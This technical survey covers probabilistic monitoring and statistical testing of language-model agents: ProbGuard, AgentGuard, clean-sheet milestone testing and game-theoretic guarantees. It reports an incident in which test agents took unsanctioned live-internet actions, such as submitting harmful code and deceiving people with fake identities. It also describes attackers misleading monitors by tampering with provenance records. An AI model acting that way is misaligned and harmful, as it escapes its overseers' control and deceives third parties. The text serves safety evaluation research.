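| ProbGuard, stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard, stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard, stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| ProbGuard, stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ProbGuard, reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold nearly eliminates unsafe runs, but the agent then completes only about one task in ten. At thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, stopping is worse than AgentSpec on both measures. Asking the model to reconsider works better than stopping. It leaves fewer unsafe runs than AgentSpec and lowers task completion by about 12 percentage points.

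The 65.37 percent reduction in unsafe actions that Dantas and colleagues report in their abstract comes from the row for reconsidering. The figure matches the current version of the paper, where the rate falls from 40.63 to 14.07 percent, but these percentages count unsafe runs, and one run can contain many actions. The survey also gives a task completion rate of 80.4 percent, which is the monitored agent's completion rate divided by the unmonitored agent's (47.74 divided by 59.38). The monitored agent completed only 47.74 percent of its tasks.

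Running PRISM at every decision took about 430 milliseconds per decision. ProbGuard avoids most of this delay by computing the value for each state in advance, so each decision takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains and 28 milliseconds for chains with 16 states. ProbGuard also used 12 percent fewer tokens than AgentSpec. In the earlier version, this comparison covers runs in which the monitors stop the agent, so part of the reduction may come from ending jobs sooner.

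### The driving experiment

The driving tests used Apollo, Baidu's software for self-driving cars, so they test the monitor more than language-model agents. ProbGuard had to predict collisions and traffic violations in simulated scenarios. Dantas and colleagues report that it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds.

Wang and Sun also ran the monitor on recordings in which nothing went wrong, and stricter thresholds produced more false alarms. The false-alarm rate was zero with a required safety probability of 0.3, 75 percent at 0.5, and 100 percent at 0.7. A perfect detection rate at 0.7 would therefore mean little, because a monitor that always warns will predict every accident.

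For a difficult left turn, the learned chain put the chance of a collision at 47 percent when the car was nearly stationary and no one ahead had right of way, and at 57 percent when someone ahead did. The estimated chance of staying safe was therefore 53 or 43 percent, so a requirement of at least 70 percent triggers a warning in both states. The risks are this high because the scenario is a stress test. A chain learned from such scenarios would greatly overestimate the danger of an ordinary drive.

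The baseline was REDriver, which measures how far a car is from breaking a rule in raw units such as metres or kilometres per hour. With its threshold at 0.4, it gave no advance warning in two of the scenarios. Wang and Sun took its thresholds from the original REDriver paper without adjusting them to the new scenarios. It is easier to set a threshold for a probability, because a probability has the same scale for speed, distance and every other variable.

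Each check took about 100 milliseconds in the driving tests. Wang and Sun consider this acceptable if the monitor runs only once every ten control cycles.

### Learning while the agent runs

Dantas and colleagues found only two systems that apply probabilistic model checking to agents' plans, ProbGuard and AgentGuard, and only ProbGuard is among their 38 studies. (The frozen-lake checks by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb arguably belong on the list too.)

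*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the model during deployment. The developer defines states and actions by hand and adds a logging call to the agent's program. Each logged move updates the model, a Markov decision process, and the model checker Storm periodically recomputes the requested probabilities. A dashboard shows the results, and the program can raise an alert or trigger a response when a value crosses a threshold. Koohestani demonstrates that AgentGuard can be attached to RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools, but reports no measurements of AgentGuard's effect on safety.

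A decision process separates the agent's choices from their outcomes, whereas ProbGuard's chain merges them. The separation is useful for worst-case questions. However, Koohestani suggests using the maximum probability of success to predict whether RepairAgent will fix a bug. That maximum assumes the best possible strategy, and the real agent may do much worse.

Suppose the records agent retries after 90% of errors and asks a person after the other 10%. Its chance of finishing a job is 0.980, but the maximum over all strategies is 0.995, which an agent reaches by always asking. Koohestani also suggests watching the minimum expected number of steps to detect loops. An agent that usually loops can still have a low minimum if the log shows it leaving the loop a few times. To predict what the agent will do, the analyst has to put the observed frequencies of its choices back into the model, which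 turns the model into a Markov chain.

A Markov chain learned during deployment can follow changes in the agent, but plain counting makes it follow them slowly. Suppose the records agent has done 10,000 jobs with an error rate of 10 percent when its owner installs a new language model that makes errors in 20 percent of jobs. After another 1,000 jobs, the error rate estimated from all 11,000 jobs is still only 10.9 percent. Giving recent runs more weight shortens the delay, but each estimate is then based on less data.

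### One state for two histories

More data can't correct a state that merges situations with different risks. Suppose the records agent recovers from a first error in a job with probability 0.9 and from a second error with probability 0.5, and otherwise corrupts the record. The abstraction has a single *error* state for both. If the recordings contain 1,000 first errors and 250 second errors, and the agent recovers from 900 of the first and 125 of the second, the learned probability of recovery is 1,025/1,250 = 0.82. This is too low for first errors and too high for second errors.

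If a monitor checks whether the agent will get past the current error without damage, no threshold lets it distinguish first errors from second errors. If the required probability is 0.7, the monitor never intervenes, although half of the second errors end in damage. If it is 0.85, the monitor intervenes at every error, including the 1,000 first errors from which the agent recovers often enough.

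A million recordings would give the same 0.82 with a smaller margin of error. The figure also depends on the mix of jobs. If second errors became as common as first ones, it would fall to 0.7 even if the agent handled both kinds as before. The PAC theorem doesn't apply here because its second assumption fails. Wang and Sun acknowledge this and name a poor abstraction as a main threat to their results.

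The kitchen example has the same weakness. In one of its states, the stove is on and the robot is away, but the time isn't up yet. The chain assigns the same probability of staying safe to a robot that left a second ago and one that has a second left to return, because both are in this state. Splitting the absence into several intervals would help, but it would add states and leave fewer recordings for each.

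Computing the worst case over all possible dependencies between events also avoids a false assumption about how they depend on one another. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this for security rules that rely on imperfect detectors, such as one that looks for personal data. Suppose two detectors each miss 5 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss the same case with probability 0.0025, but if they always fail together, the probability is 0.05. The method computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds however the errors are correlated. It still needs each detector's error rate, and a rate averaged over different histories would cause the same problem as the merged *error* state.

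### Interventions change the agent

ProbGuard's chain describes how an agent behaves without intervention. It is the right model for deciding whether to intervene, but it can't predict the effect of intervening. In the household test, stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 left 2.60 percent of runs unsafe, while asking the model to reconsider at the same threshold left 14.07 percent. The chain's probabilities are the same in both cases because it contains no information about how the model responds to a warning, so Wang and Sun could measure the difference only by running the monitored agent.

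A chain learned from recordings of a monitored agent can also be misleading. Suppose the records agent always retries after an error, so its chance of avoiding damage from *error* is 0.783. The monitor requires 0.8, so it takes over at every error and asks a person instead. In the new recordings, jobs with an error avoid damage 95 percent of the time. If the owner learns a new chain from these recordings, its *error* state meets the requirement and the monitor stops intervening. The agent then goes back to retrying, and its chance of avoiding damage after an error falls back to 0.783.

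To prevent this, the analyst can record each intervention as an action in a decision process and estimate its outcomes separately. The model would then have a damage risk of 0.217 for leaving the agent alone and 0.05 for taking over. This separation is especially important for a system like AgentGuard, which learns from the same runs in which it may trigger responses.

Tests on old recordings can't measure how the model reacts to enforcement either. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates monitors by replaying recorded runs and checking whether they detect the violations. It leaves the study of how agents adapt to enforcement to future work. It also shows that attackers can mislead a monitor whose rules depend on the history by tampering with the record of where data came from.

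### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

The clearest evidence of how agents react to blocking comes from a test by Sah and colleagues on the τ-bench benchmark. They counted safe and unsafe successes separately and found that blocking up to 94 percent of forbidden actions still left fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. Blocking also raised token use to 2.0 to 2.8 times its previous level, because a blocked agent has to revise its plan and try again.

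Dantas and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this, which no study in their review has tested. A transcript that contains a refusal is probably rare in the model's training data, so the model makes more mistakes after one, and each mistake makes the transcript more unusual. In the worst case, the number of mistakes then grows with the square of the number of steps instead of linearly.

They give the τ-bench finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on one benchmark. Even without blocking, small models may complete few tasks safely, so the 5 percent doesn't measure the harm that blocking does.

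Agent-C, another system in the survey, had the opposite effect. It blocks a forbidden tool call while the model is still generating it, so the model generates a permitted call instead and presumably never receives a refusal. With GPT-5, rule compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and task success rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. GPT-5 is much stronger than the two models in the τ-bench study, so the type of intervention may explain only part of the difference.

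ProbGuard's household results don't include a separate count of runs that were both safe and complete, but the published percentages put limits on the share of such runs. Without a monitor, the share was between 18.75 and 59.38 percent, depending on how many completed runs were unsafe. When the monitor prompted the model to reconsider, the share was between 33.67 and 47.74 percent, so it may have risen or fallen. With stopping at a threshold of 0.9, it was at most 10.42 percent. The strictest monitor prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed safely.

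## Estimating a failure rate from repeated runs

Statistical model checking estimates how often an agent fails without building a Markov chain. It runs the complete agent many times, checks each finished run against the requirement, and uses the share of failures to bound the probability of failure. Because it counts the outcomes of whole runs, it avoids the errors a learned chain can make by merging two histories into one state. Every run must end or have a limit on its length, because an unfinished run doesn't show whether the agent would eventually have completed the job.

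### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails with an unknown probability p in each run, and n independent runs produce no failure. A clean record like this has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the 3/n rule, 30 clean runs support an upper bound of about 10 percent on the failure rate, and 300 clean runs support a bound of about 1 percent. For 30 jobs without damage, the smoothed Markov chains in the previous section gave a risk of 0.0032 or 0.0252, depending on a constant the analyst chose. The 3/n rule needs no such constant, and under it 30 clean jobs can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 percent.

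The rule needs 299 clean runs to show that damage has a probability of at most 0.01. If the records agent always asks a person, its true risk is 0.005, well within the limit, but it still has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 jobs without damage. A fairer test would use more runs and allow a few failures. But the analyst has to fix the number of runs and allowed failures in advance, because someone who discards every batch with a failure and starts again will eventually get a clean batch from almost any agent.

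When some runs fail, the observed share of failures, p̂, is an estimate of p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To see why, let S be the number of failures and t any positive number. If p̂ is too high by at least ε, then e^(t(S − np)) is at least e^(tnε). The probability that a positive random quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. Because the runs are independent, the mean of e^(t(S − np)) is a product of n equal factors, each at most e^(t²/8). The chance of such an overestimate is therefore at most e^(nt²/8 − tnε). This bound is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers underestimates, which explains the factor of 2.

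To keep the chance of a large error below δ, the analyst needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence (ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05), the formula gives 18,445 runs. For an error of at most 0.1 it gives 185, because making the error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many runs. The formula holds for every p, so it gives more runs than necessary when failures are rare. The records agent fails with probability 0.0217 when it always retries, and for that rate a standard approximation gives about 820 runs for an error of at most 0.01 at the same confidence.

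Neither rule depends on the number of states or the length of the text. Applying them takes as long as running the agent.

### What the language model adds to the cost

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, measured this cost with MultiVeStA, a statistical model checker. It treats a simulation as a black box that it can reset, advance by one step and query for a value. They applied it to Schelling's model of segregation, in which about 320 agents from two groups live on a 20 × 20 grid. An agent moves to a random empty cell if fewer than 70 percent of its neighbours belong to its own group. In a second version, one agent used a small Qwen3.5 model to decide which neighbours were similar.

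MultiVeStA estimated the average share of satisfied agents at each of 60 steps and ran simulations until its 95 percent confidence intervals were at most 0.1 wide. It needed 20 simulations both with and without the language model. These took about 2 seconds without the model and 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours, with it. Each simulation with the model made 61 calls, at about 7.3 seconds per call.

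The two versions gave statistically indistinguishable results, but this was a weak test of the model's influence. One agent's satisfaction changes the share by only 0.3 percentage points, and the temperature was zero.

Twenty simulations were enough because an average over 320 agents hardly varies between simulations. The result of a yes/no requirement varies much more, and Hoeffding's formula gives 738 runs for an interval of the same width. Those runs would take nearly four days one after another on the same machine, and the 18,445 runs from the earlier example would take about 95 days.

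### Tasks that take several successes

Testing complete runs is even less practical if the feared outcome requires a series of unlikely steps, as when an agent sets up its own servers without permission. In tests of Google's Gemini 1.0 models, Phuong and colleagues (2024) instead divided each dangerous task into milestones and gave the agent several tries at each one, starting from a prepared state just before it. A success in these tests is a step towards harm, so the best result is a record with no successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls such a record a clean sheet.

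One study asked what test runs with no failures prove about an agent that can retry. In its model, the agent must pass k milestones in order and has at most B attempts, each at one milestone. A failed attempt sends the agent back to its last checkpoint. If there are no checkpoints, it returns to the beginning, but if there is one after every milestone, it loses only the attempt.

Suppose there are four milestones, the agent passes each with probability 0.01 per attempt, and it has 100 attempts. If every failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. Such a series can start at any of the first 97 attempts, with probability 0.01⁴ each time, so the risk that the agent passes all four milestones is about one in a million. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes among the 100 attempts are enough, and the risk is about 1 in 54.

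The general bound comes from the same kind of counting. Checkpoints divide the task into a segments, and the agent has to pass each segment in an unbroken series of successes. If pᵢ is the chance of passing milestone i, then

Pr(complete within B attempts) ≤ C(B − k + a, a) · p₁p₂…pₖ

C(m, a), the number of ways to choose a items from m, counts the combinations of attempts at which the segments could end. The agent may change its approach between attempts, as long as nothing in its history raises its chance at milestone i above pᵢ.

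### How much evidence a clean sheet needs

The main theorem gives the smallest clean sheet that can certify a risk of at most ε when the tester accepts a probability α of certifying an unsafe agent. If success is rare, the number of failed tests is approximately

N ≈ ln(1/α) · (Bᵃ / (a! ε))^(1/K)

where K is the number of milestones in the a segments. A rough derivation uses the 3/n rule again. For a large budget, C(B − k + a, a) is close to Bᵃ/a!. If all milestones have the same success probability p, the risk therefore reaches ε when Bᵃpᴷ/a! = ε, which gives p = (a! ε/Bᵃ)^(1/K). To rule out this p, the tester needs (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ α, so N is about ln(1/α)/p. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that no valid testing plan can do better in the limit, even if it adapts to earlier results.

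The exponent of B is a/K. With four milestones, the exponent is 1/4 if a failure erases all progress, 1/2 if there is a checkpoint in the middle, and 1 if the agent keeps all its progress. Giving the agent 10,000 times as many attempts therefore multiplies the required evidence by 10, 100 or 10,000, respectively.

The table compares these three rules for four milestones. The evidence column is for a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 and a million attempts. The last column lists how many attempts ten tests per milestone can cover with a risk limit of 1 in 100 if all of them fail. Both columns use a confidence level of 97.5 percent. The middle row and the second column are calculated from the formulas above and, for full progress, the binomial distribution.

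| A failure erases | Risk at p = 0.01 and 100 attempts | Failed tests needed for a million attempts | Attempts covered by 40 failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,200 | 169 |
| Progress since the middle checkpoint | at most 1 in 21,000 | about 31,000 | 20 |
| Nothing | about 1 in 54 | about 16 million | 10 |

In the formula, a and K count only segments that the agent is still unlikely to finish within its budget. Suppose a checkpoint splits the task into a segment of three milestones and a segment of one. With enough attempts, the agent will almost certainly pass the single milestone, so failed tests there no longer provide useful evidence. The exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and an efficient tester divides nearly all tests equally among the other three milestones.

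Steps that always succeed, such as scripted setup, also help the tester, because the agent has to use attempts on them after every full reset. In an example with 100 attempts and six steps, three of which always succeed, accounting for this reduced the required number of failed tests from 78 to 63.

### What forty failures proved about Gemini

The last column of the table uses real results from the task "Implement paper", on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided tries at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues reported that a complete trial had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of succeeding, but made no claim about repeated attempts.

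Forty failures rule out, at 97.5 percent confidence, that all four milestones have a success probability above 0.088, since (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 1/40. An uninterrupted pass through all four then has a probability of at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. With full resets, the risk of at least one such pass stays below 1 percent over 166 chances. The first chance takes four attempts and each further attempt adds another, so 166 chances take 169 attempts, the number in the table. A more exact computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185.

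Ten failures at one milestone show only that its success probability is at most 0.31. Multiplying four such bounds gives an upper bound of 0.009 for a single pass, about 150 times the bound from treating all forty tests together.

All these numbers depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption: the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment is never higher than its chance from the prepared state. Running the tests can't confirm this. An agent that reaches a milestone on its own may have learned something useful on the way, and one that remembers its failures may improve. The bound also assumes there is no other route to the goal.

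A hidden common cause can also make the true risk exceed the bound. Suppose that in one tenth of campaigns the agent succeeds at everything, perhaps because a server has a weak password, and in the rest it succeeds at nothing. Fresh tests at each milestone show a success rate of 10 percent. For two milestones and two attempts, the model predicts a risk of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, but the true risk is 10 percent.

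### Testing requirements in the middle of a run

Testing a nested PCTL formula by sampling also requires starting runs from a prepared state. For example, a formula might require that whenever the records agent is in *error*, its chance of finishing is at least 0.9. A complete run that passes through an error shows only whether the agent finished that time. To estimate the chance of finishing, the analyst has to save the situation at the error, including the transcript and the database, and run the agent from there many times.

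In the four-state model, all errors are the same state, so one batch of runs would be enough to estimate the chance of finishing after an error. But a real agent reaches each error with a different transcript, and each transcript needs its own batch. Suppose 299 jobs contain 30 errors. Estimating the chance of finishing from one of them to within 0.05 takes 738 runs at 95 percent confidence. Thirty estimates could easily include one or two that are off by more than 0.05, so the analyst has to divide the permitted 5 percent chance of a wrong estimate among them. This raises the number to 1,419 runs per error, or about 42,600 in total.

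An analyst who repeats runs can show only that the requirement holds in most runs, because no finite sample can establish that it holds with probability 1. The analyst may also be unable to save a situation and rerun the agent from it if the agent depends on an outside service that nobody can reset.

### Ten runs out of 122

Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, show how hard it can be to interpret a failure rate. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, which involved seven models and two simulated networks. AISI found 19 such actions, including attempts to get harmful code into an open-source project and to deceive real people with fake identities. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.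 Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) dates the disclosure to 4 August and mentions similar findings by another testing firm on the same day.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2 percent. A common way to put an interval around such a share is the Wilson interval, which contains every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For all 122 runs, the 95 percent interval is 4.5 to 14.4 percent. It contains the failure rates from which the observed share is at most 1.96 standard errors away. The interval is only illustrative, because it combines models that behaved very differently. Of the ten affected runs, nine involved Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

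| Model | Affected runs | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8.0% |

With a different mix of models, the overall share would have changed even if each model had behaved exactly as before.

The separate intervals are also too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Some progress therefore carried over between runs, so a risk bound that assumes a full reset would have been too low. Several runs also shared a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by the intended route.

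Suppose 120 runs come in 12 batches of ten, and all runs in a batch have the same outcome. If one batch fails, the share of failed runs is again about 8 percent, but the evidence amounts to one failure in 12 trials, so the Wilson interval is 1.5 to 35 percent.

AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the rate doesn't apply to the public versions of these models. No one had set out to measure the rate. AISI noticed the behaviour through a security alert about unusual traffic and decided afterwards which actions counted. For a planned estimate, an evaluator would have to define the forbidden actions before the first run.

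### When test runs stop being representative

The sampling rules require independent runs from the distribution the agent will face in use. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard sampling theory doesn't directly apply to language-model agents, partly because each step depends on earlier ones. Because of this dependence, an analyst can't count steps as independent trials, but can still count complete runs if each starts afresh under the same conditions.

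An update to the model changes the conditions under which earlier runs were recorded, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that the failure probabilities must then be estimated from new runs. If an analyst records 150 runs without a failure before an update and 150 after it, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2 percent on the new version's failure rate, not the 1 percent that 300 runs would support.

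Opponents cause a different problem because they can learn from earlier runs. Completing 300 jobs for ordinary customers without a failure doesn't give an upper bound on the success rate of an attacker who searches for a prompt that works and then repeats it. In Foster's matching-pennies experiment, five replies to a prompt were enough for an opponent to profit from a model's habits. A worst-case proof also covers opponents missing from the sample, as long as the formal model allows their choices.

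Runs made close together in time can miss failures that share a cause. Suppose a database returns corrupted data on one day in twenty, and the agent fails every job on those days. An analyst who runs 300 jobs on a single day has a 95 percent chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the risk is at most 1 percent, although the long-run rate is 5 percent. Running five jobs a day on 60 days would give the analyst a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad day.

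### Two checks that may fail together

Common causes of failure matter most when a design relies on several safeguards. If two checks each miss 5 percent of harmful actions, like the detectors in the previous section, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0 percent, when their misses never overlap, to 5 percent, when they always fail together.

For any two events with probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen is between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b), and the probability that at least one happens is between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b). These limits are called Fréchet bounds.

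The effect of correlated failures on reliability depends on the design. Bensalem and colleagues consider three layers that must all work. If each works with probability 0.95, the system works with probability at least 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 − 2 = 0.85, and the probability is higher than this minimum if failures tend to coincide. With redundant checks, where one working check is enough, coinciding failures make the system more likely to fail.

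Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute the worst case for longer chains of events. In one example, an agent uses a tool to remove confidential data from file A, adds file B, and sends the result to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the tool fails with probability 0.1. A leak occurs if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the tool fails.

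If the events are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. In the worst case, every tool failure happens when A is sensitive and B is not, and the probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 30 percent or more would allow this one only if its risk estimate is based on independence.

The exact method treats the probability of each combination of facts as unknown and finds the values that make a leak most likely while matching the known rates. Because the number of combinations doubles with each added fact, the monitor uses a faster version that tracks only single facts and pairs. This version can make the bound on the leak probability too high but never too low. Repeated tests give a confidence bound on the tool's failure rate, which reduces to the 3/n rule when no test fails.

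The team took 197 recorded sequences of terminal commands and excluded those too complex to solve exactly. On the rest, the fast version flagged every action whose worst-case risk exceeded 20 percent, while a simulation that assumed independence flagged 60 percent of these actions. This comparison favours the worst-case method because the test defined a violation by worst-case risk rather than actual leaks. The team also generated the input probabilities at random.

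Worst-case bounds become less useful as runs get longer. If an agent combines 20 files, each sensitive with probability 0.05, the bound on the probability that the result is sensitive is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so a monitor would block every attempt to send it. If the files were independent, the probability would be 0.64. The method can use known correlations to tighten its bound. It assumes that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail.

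An analyst who can test two checks together can directly measure how often both miss the same error. Suppose the records agent always retries, and two checks inspect each update before it reaches the database. If each check misses 5 percent of corrupted updates, the probability of damage falls from 0.0217 to at most 0.0011, however the misses are correlated. If the analyst then runs both checks on 300 independent, representative corrupted updates and none gets past both, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the joint miss rate, and therefore about 0.0002 on the probability of damage.

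## What a player can guarantee against a language-model opponent

A guarantee against an attacker has to hold whatever the attacker does, so a failure rate measured with ordinary customers can't provide one. Engineers can state such guarantees in logics designed for games, but whether a guarantee holds depends heavily on how they describe the opponent.

### Stochastic games and coalitions

A stochastic game extends a Markov decision process to several players. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. In a concurrent game, the players choose at the same time, and their combined actions determine the probabilities of the next states.

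Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman published in 2002, describes what a group of players, called a coalition, can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F goal means that coalition A has a strategy under which every run reaches the goal, whatever the other players do. The probabilistic form, PATL, adds a probability bound, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥p[F goal] means that coalition A has a strategy that reaches the goal with probability at least p, whatever the other players do.

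PCTL has no coalitions and requires a property to hold however the choices in a decision process are made. In PATL, the coalition needs one strategy that works against every strategy of the other players. The two definitions agree when the coalition is empty. *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (Šimaitis, 2013) gives both definitions.

Suppose that whenever the records agent is in *working*, the customer sends either a clear request, which leads to an error with probability 0.1, or a confusing one, which leads to an error with probability 0.3. In *error*, the agent retries or asks a person, as before. The table shows the lowest probability of damage that each coalition can guarantee from the start of a job.

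| Coalition | Lowest guaranteed damage | How the coalition achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.0789 | – |
| Customer | 0.0217 | Sends clear requests |
| Agent | 0.0150 | Always asks a person |
| Agent and customer | 0.0050 | Both of these |

The PCTL formula P≤0.015[F damage] is false because a careless agent and a hostile customer can raise the risk to 0.0789. The PATL formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩P≤0.015[F damage] is true because the agent can ask a person, which keeps the risk at 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 even if every request is confusing.

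The PATL formula shows only that a good strategy exists. If a language model makes the decision in the *error* state, it may not follow that strategy. An engineer who can't make the model follow it should leave the model out of the coalition, which gives 0.0789 with a hostile customer and 0.0217 with a cooperative one.

### How PRISM-games evaluates a formula

PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM, evaluates nested formulas from the inside out, as in PCTL model checking. For a strategic formula, it merges the coalition into one player and everyone else into an opponent, then applies value iteration. Parker's *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* gives the rule for the highest probability of reaching a goal. In each pass, the algorithm takes the maximum over the available actions in the coalition's states and the minimum in the opponent's.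 For a harmful target such as damage, the coalition minimises and the opponent maximises.

In a turn-based game, a player always has an optimal strategy that uses no memory or randomisation. Concurrent games usually require randomisation, because an opponent can easily exploit a player who always makes the same choice. The tool therefore solves a small one-round game at every state, using linear programming to find the best probabilities for the coalition's actions.

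*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors, where a player tries to win a round before the opponent does. At first, a win has value 1 and everything else has value 0. Choosing each move with probability 1/3 wins a third of the time, so the first pass gives 1/3. A draw leads to another round, which now has value 1/3, so the second pass gives (1 + 0 + 1/3)/3 = 4/9. The next two passes give 13/27 and 40/81, and the values approach 1/2.

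The main practical limit is the number of states. Šimaitis modelled a protocol in which sensors form teams, and the game had about 731,000 states with five sensors and 8.2 million with six. Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested their methods on models of robots, computer networks and security protocols. To apply the same methods to a language model, an engineer has to supply the states and probabilities, and the calculation can't show whether they are accurate.

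### Four answers for the same game

A win-or-lose version of matching pennies shows how much depends on this description. Column, a program, wins if the choices don't match (Top with Right, or Bottom with Left). Otherwise Row, a language model, wins.

Suppose first that Row may play any strategy. If Column plays Right with probability r, it wins with probability r against Top and 1 − r against Bottom. Column can guarantee only the smaller of these, which is largest when r = 1/2, at 0.5. Row can hold Column to 0.5 by playing Top and Bottom with equal probability. In PATL, ⟨⟨Column⟩⟩P≥0.5[F win] is therefore true, and it is false for any higher bound. ATL can express only that neither player can force a win on every run, not the probability that Column can guarantee.

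Now suppose Row plays Top with probability 0.95 in every game, independently of everything else. Row no longer has a choice, so the game becomes a decision process with Column as the only player. Column always plays Right and wins with probability 0.95.

Finally, suppose Row always takes the action its prompt lists first, and a fair coin decides the order. Column always wins if it sees the order, but otherwise Row's choice looks like a coin toss, and Column wins half the time whatever it does.

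| Description of Row | What Column sees | Column's best probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| May do anything | Nothing before it chooses | 0.5 |
| Plays Top with probability 0.95 | Nothing before it chooses | 0.95 |
| Takes the first-listed action | The order | 1 |
| Takes the first-listed action | Not the order | 0.5 |

All four numbers are correct for their models, but only the 0.5 in the first row is guaranteed against any opponent. To win with probability 0.95, Column has to give up this guarantee and always play Right, but then it never wins if Row switches to Bottom. As a compromise, Column can play Right with probability 0.7, which wins with probability 0.68 against the predicted Row and at least 0.3 against any Row. If the engineer knows only that Row plays Top with a probability between 0.9 and 1, always playing Right guarantees Column a win probability of at least 0.9.

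The 0.95 figure fits Foster's reasoning models when Top carried a large prize, but this game has no such prize. Foster also cites Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), who found that models playing matching pennies end up choosing the same action almost every time. But when neither action was clearly better, Foster's models usually took the first one listed, which may be closer to what a real model would do in this game. An engineer would have to test the exact prompt to find out.

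### A guarantee is not an equilibrium

In the win-or-lose game, an even mix is both Column's equilibrium strategy and its safest one. This follows from the minimax theorem, which applies when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Foster's game doesn't have this property, and the two strategies differ in it.

At k = 8, Column's equilibrium strategy is to play Left one time in eight. This earns Column 1.5u on average if Row mixes evenly, but only 1/8 · 2u + 7/8 · u = 1.125u if Row always plays Bottom. Playing Left half the time would earn Column 1.5u on average whatever Row does.

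PRISM-games can express this guarantee in rPATL, an extension of PATL with expected rewards. The formula is ⟨⟨Column⟩⟩R≥1.5u[C≤1], where R is the expected reward and C≤1 means the total over one step. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also added formulas about equilibria, for players whose goals differ but are not directly opposed. These formulas assume that no player deviates from the equilibrium, which is a strong assumption for a language-model opponent, given how Foster's models played.

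### When a player can't see the whole state

Whether Column sees the order matters so much that the formal model has to record it. *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) does this with a relation for each agent that links the states the agent can't tell apart. A strategy is uniform if it gives the same distribution over actions in all linked states.

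Their version of PATL limits the coalition to uniform memoryless strategies. A coalition formula holds if some choice of these strategies meets the probability bound against every strategy of the other agents. Those agents may see the whole state, remember the whole history and randomise.

The definition also has to specify from which states the strategy must work. Suppose the coin has already put Top first in Row's prompt, but Column can't see this. Under the objective interpretation, a strategy only has to work from the actual state. Column can therefore win with probability 1 by always playing Right, although it can't know that Right is the correct choice. Under the subjective interpretation, the same strategy must also work from every state that looks the same to Column, including the one where Bottom comes first, so the best guarantee is 0.5. An engineer who has to write the program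 before knowing the order needs this second figure.

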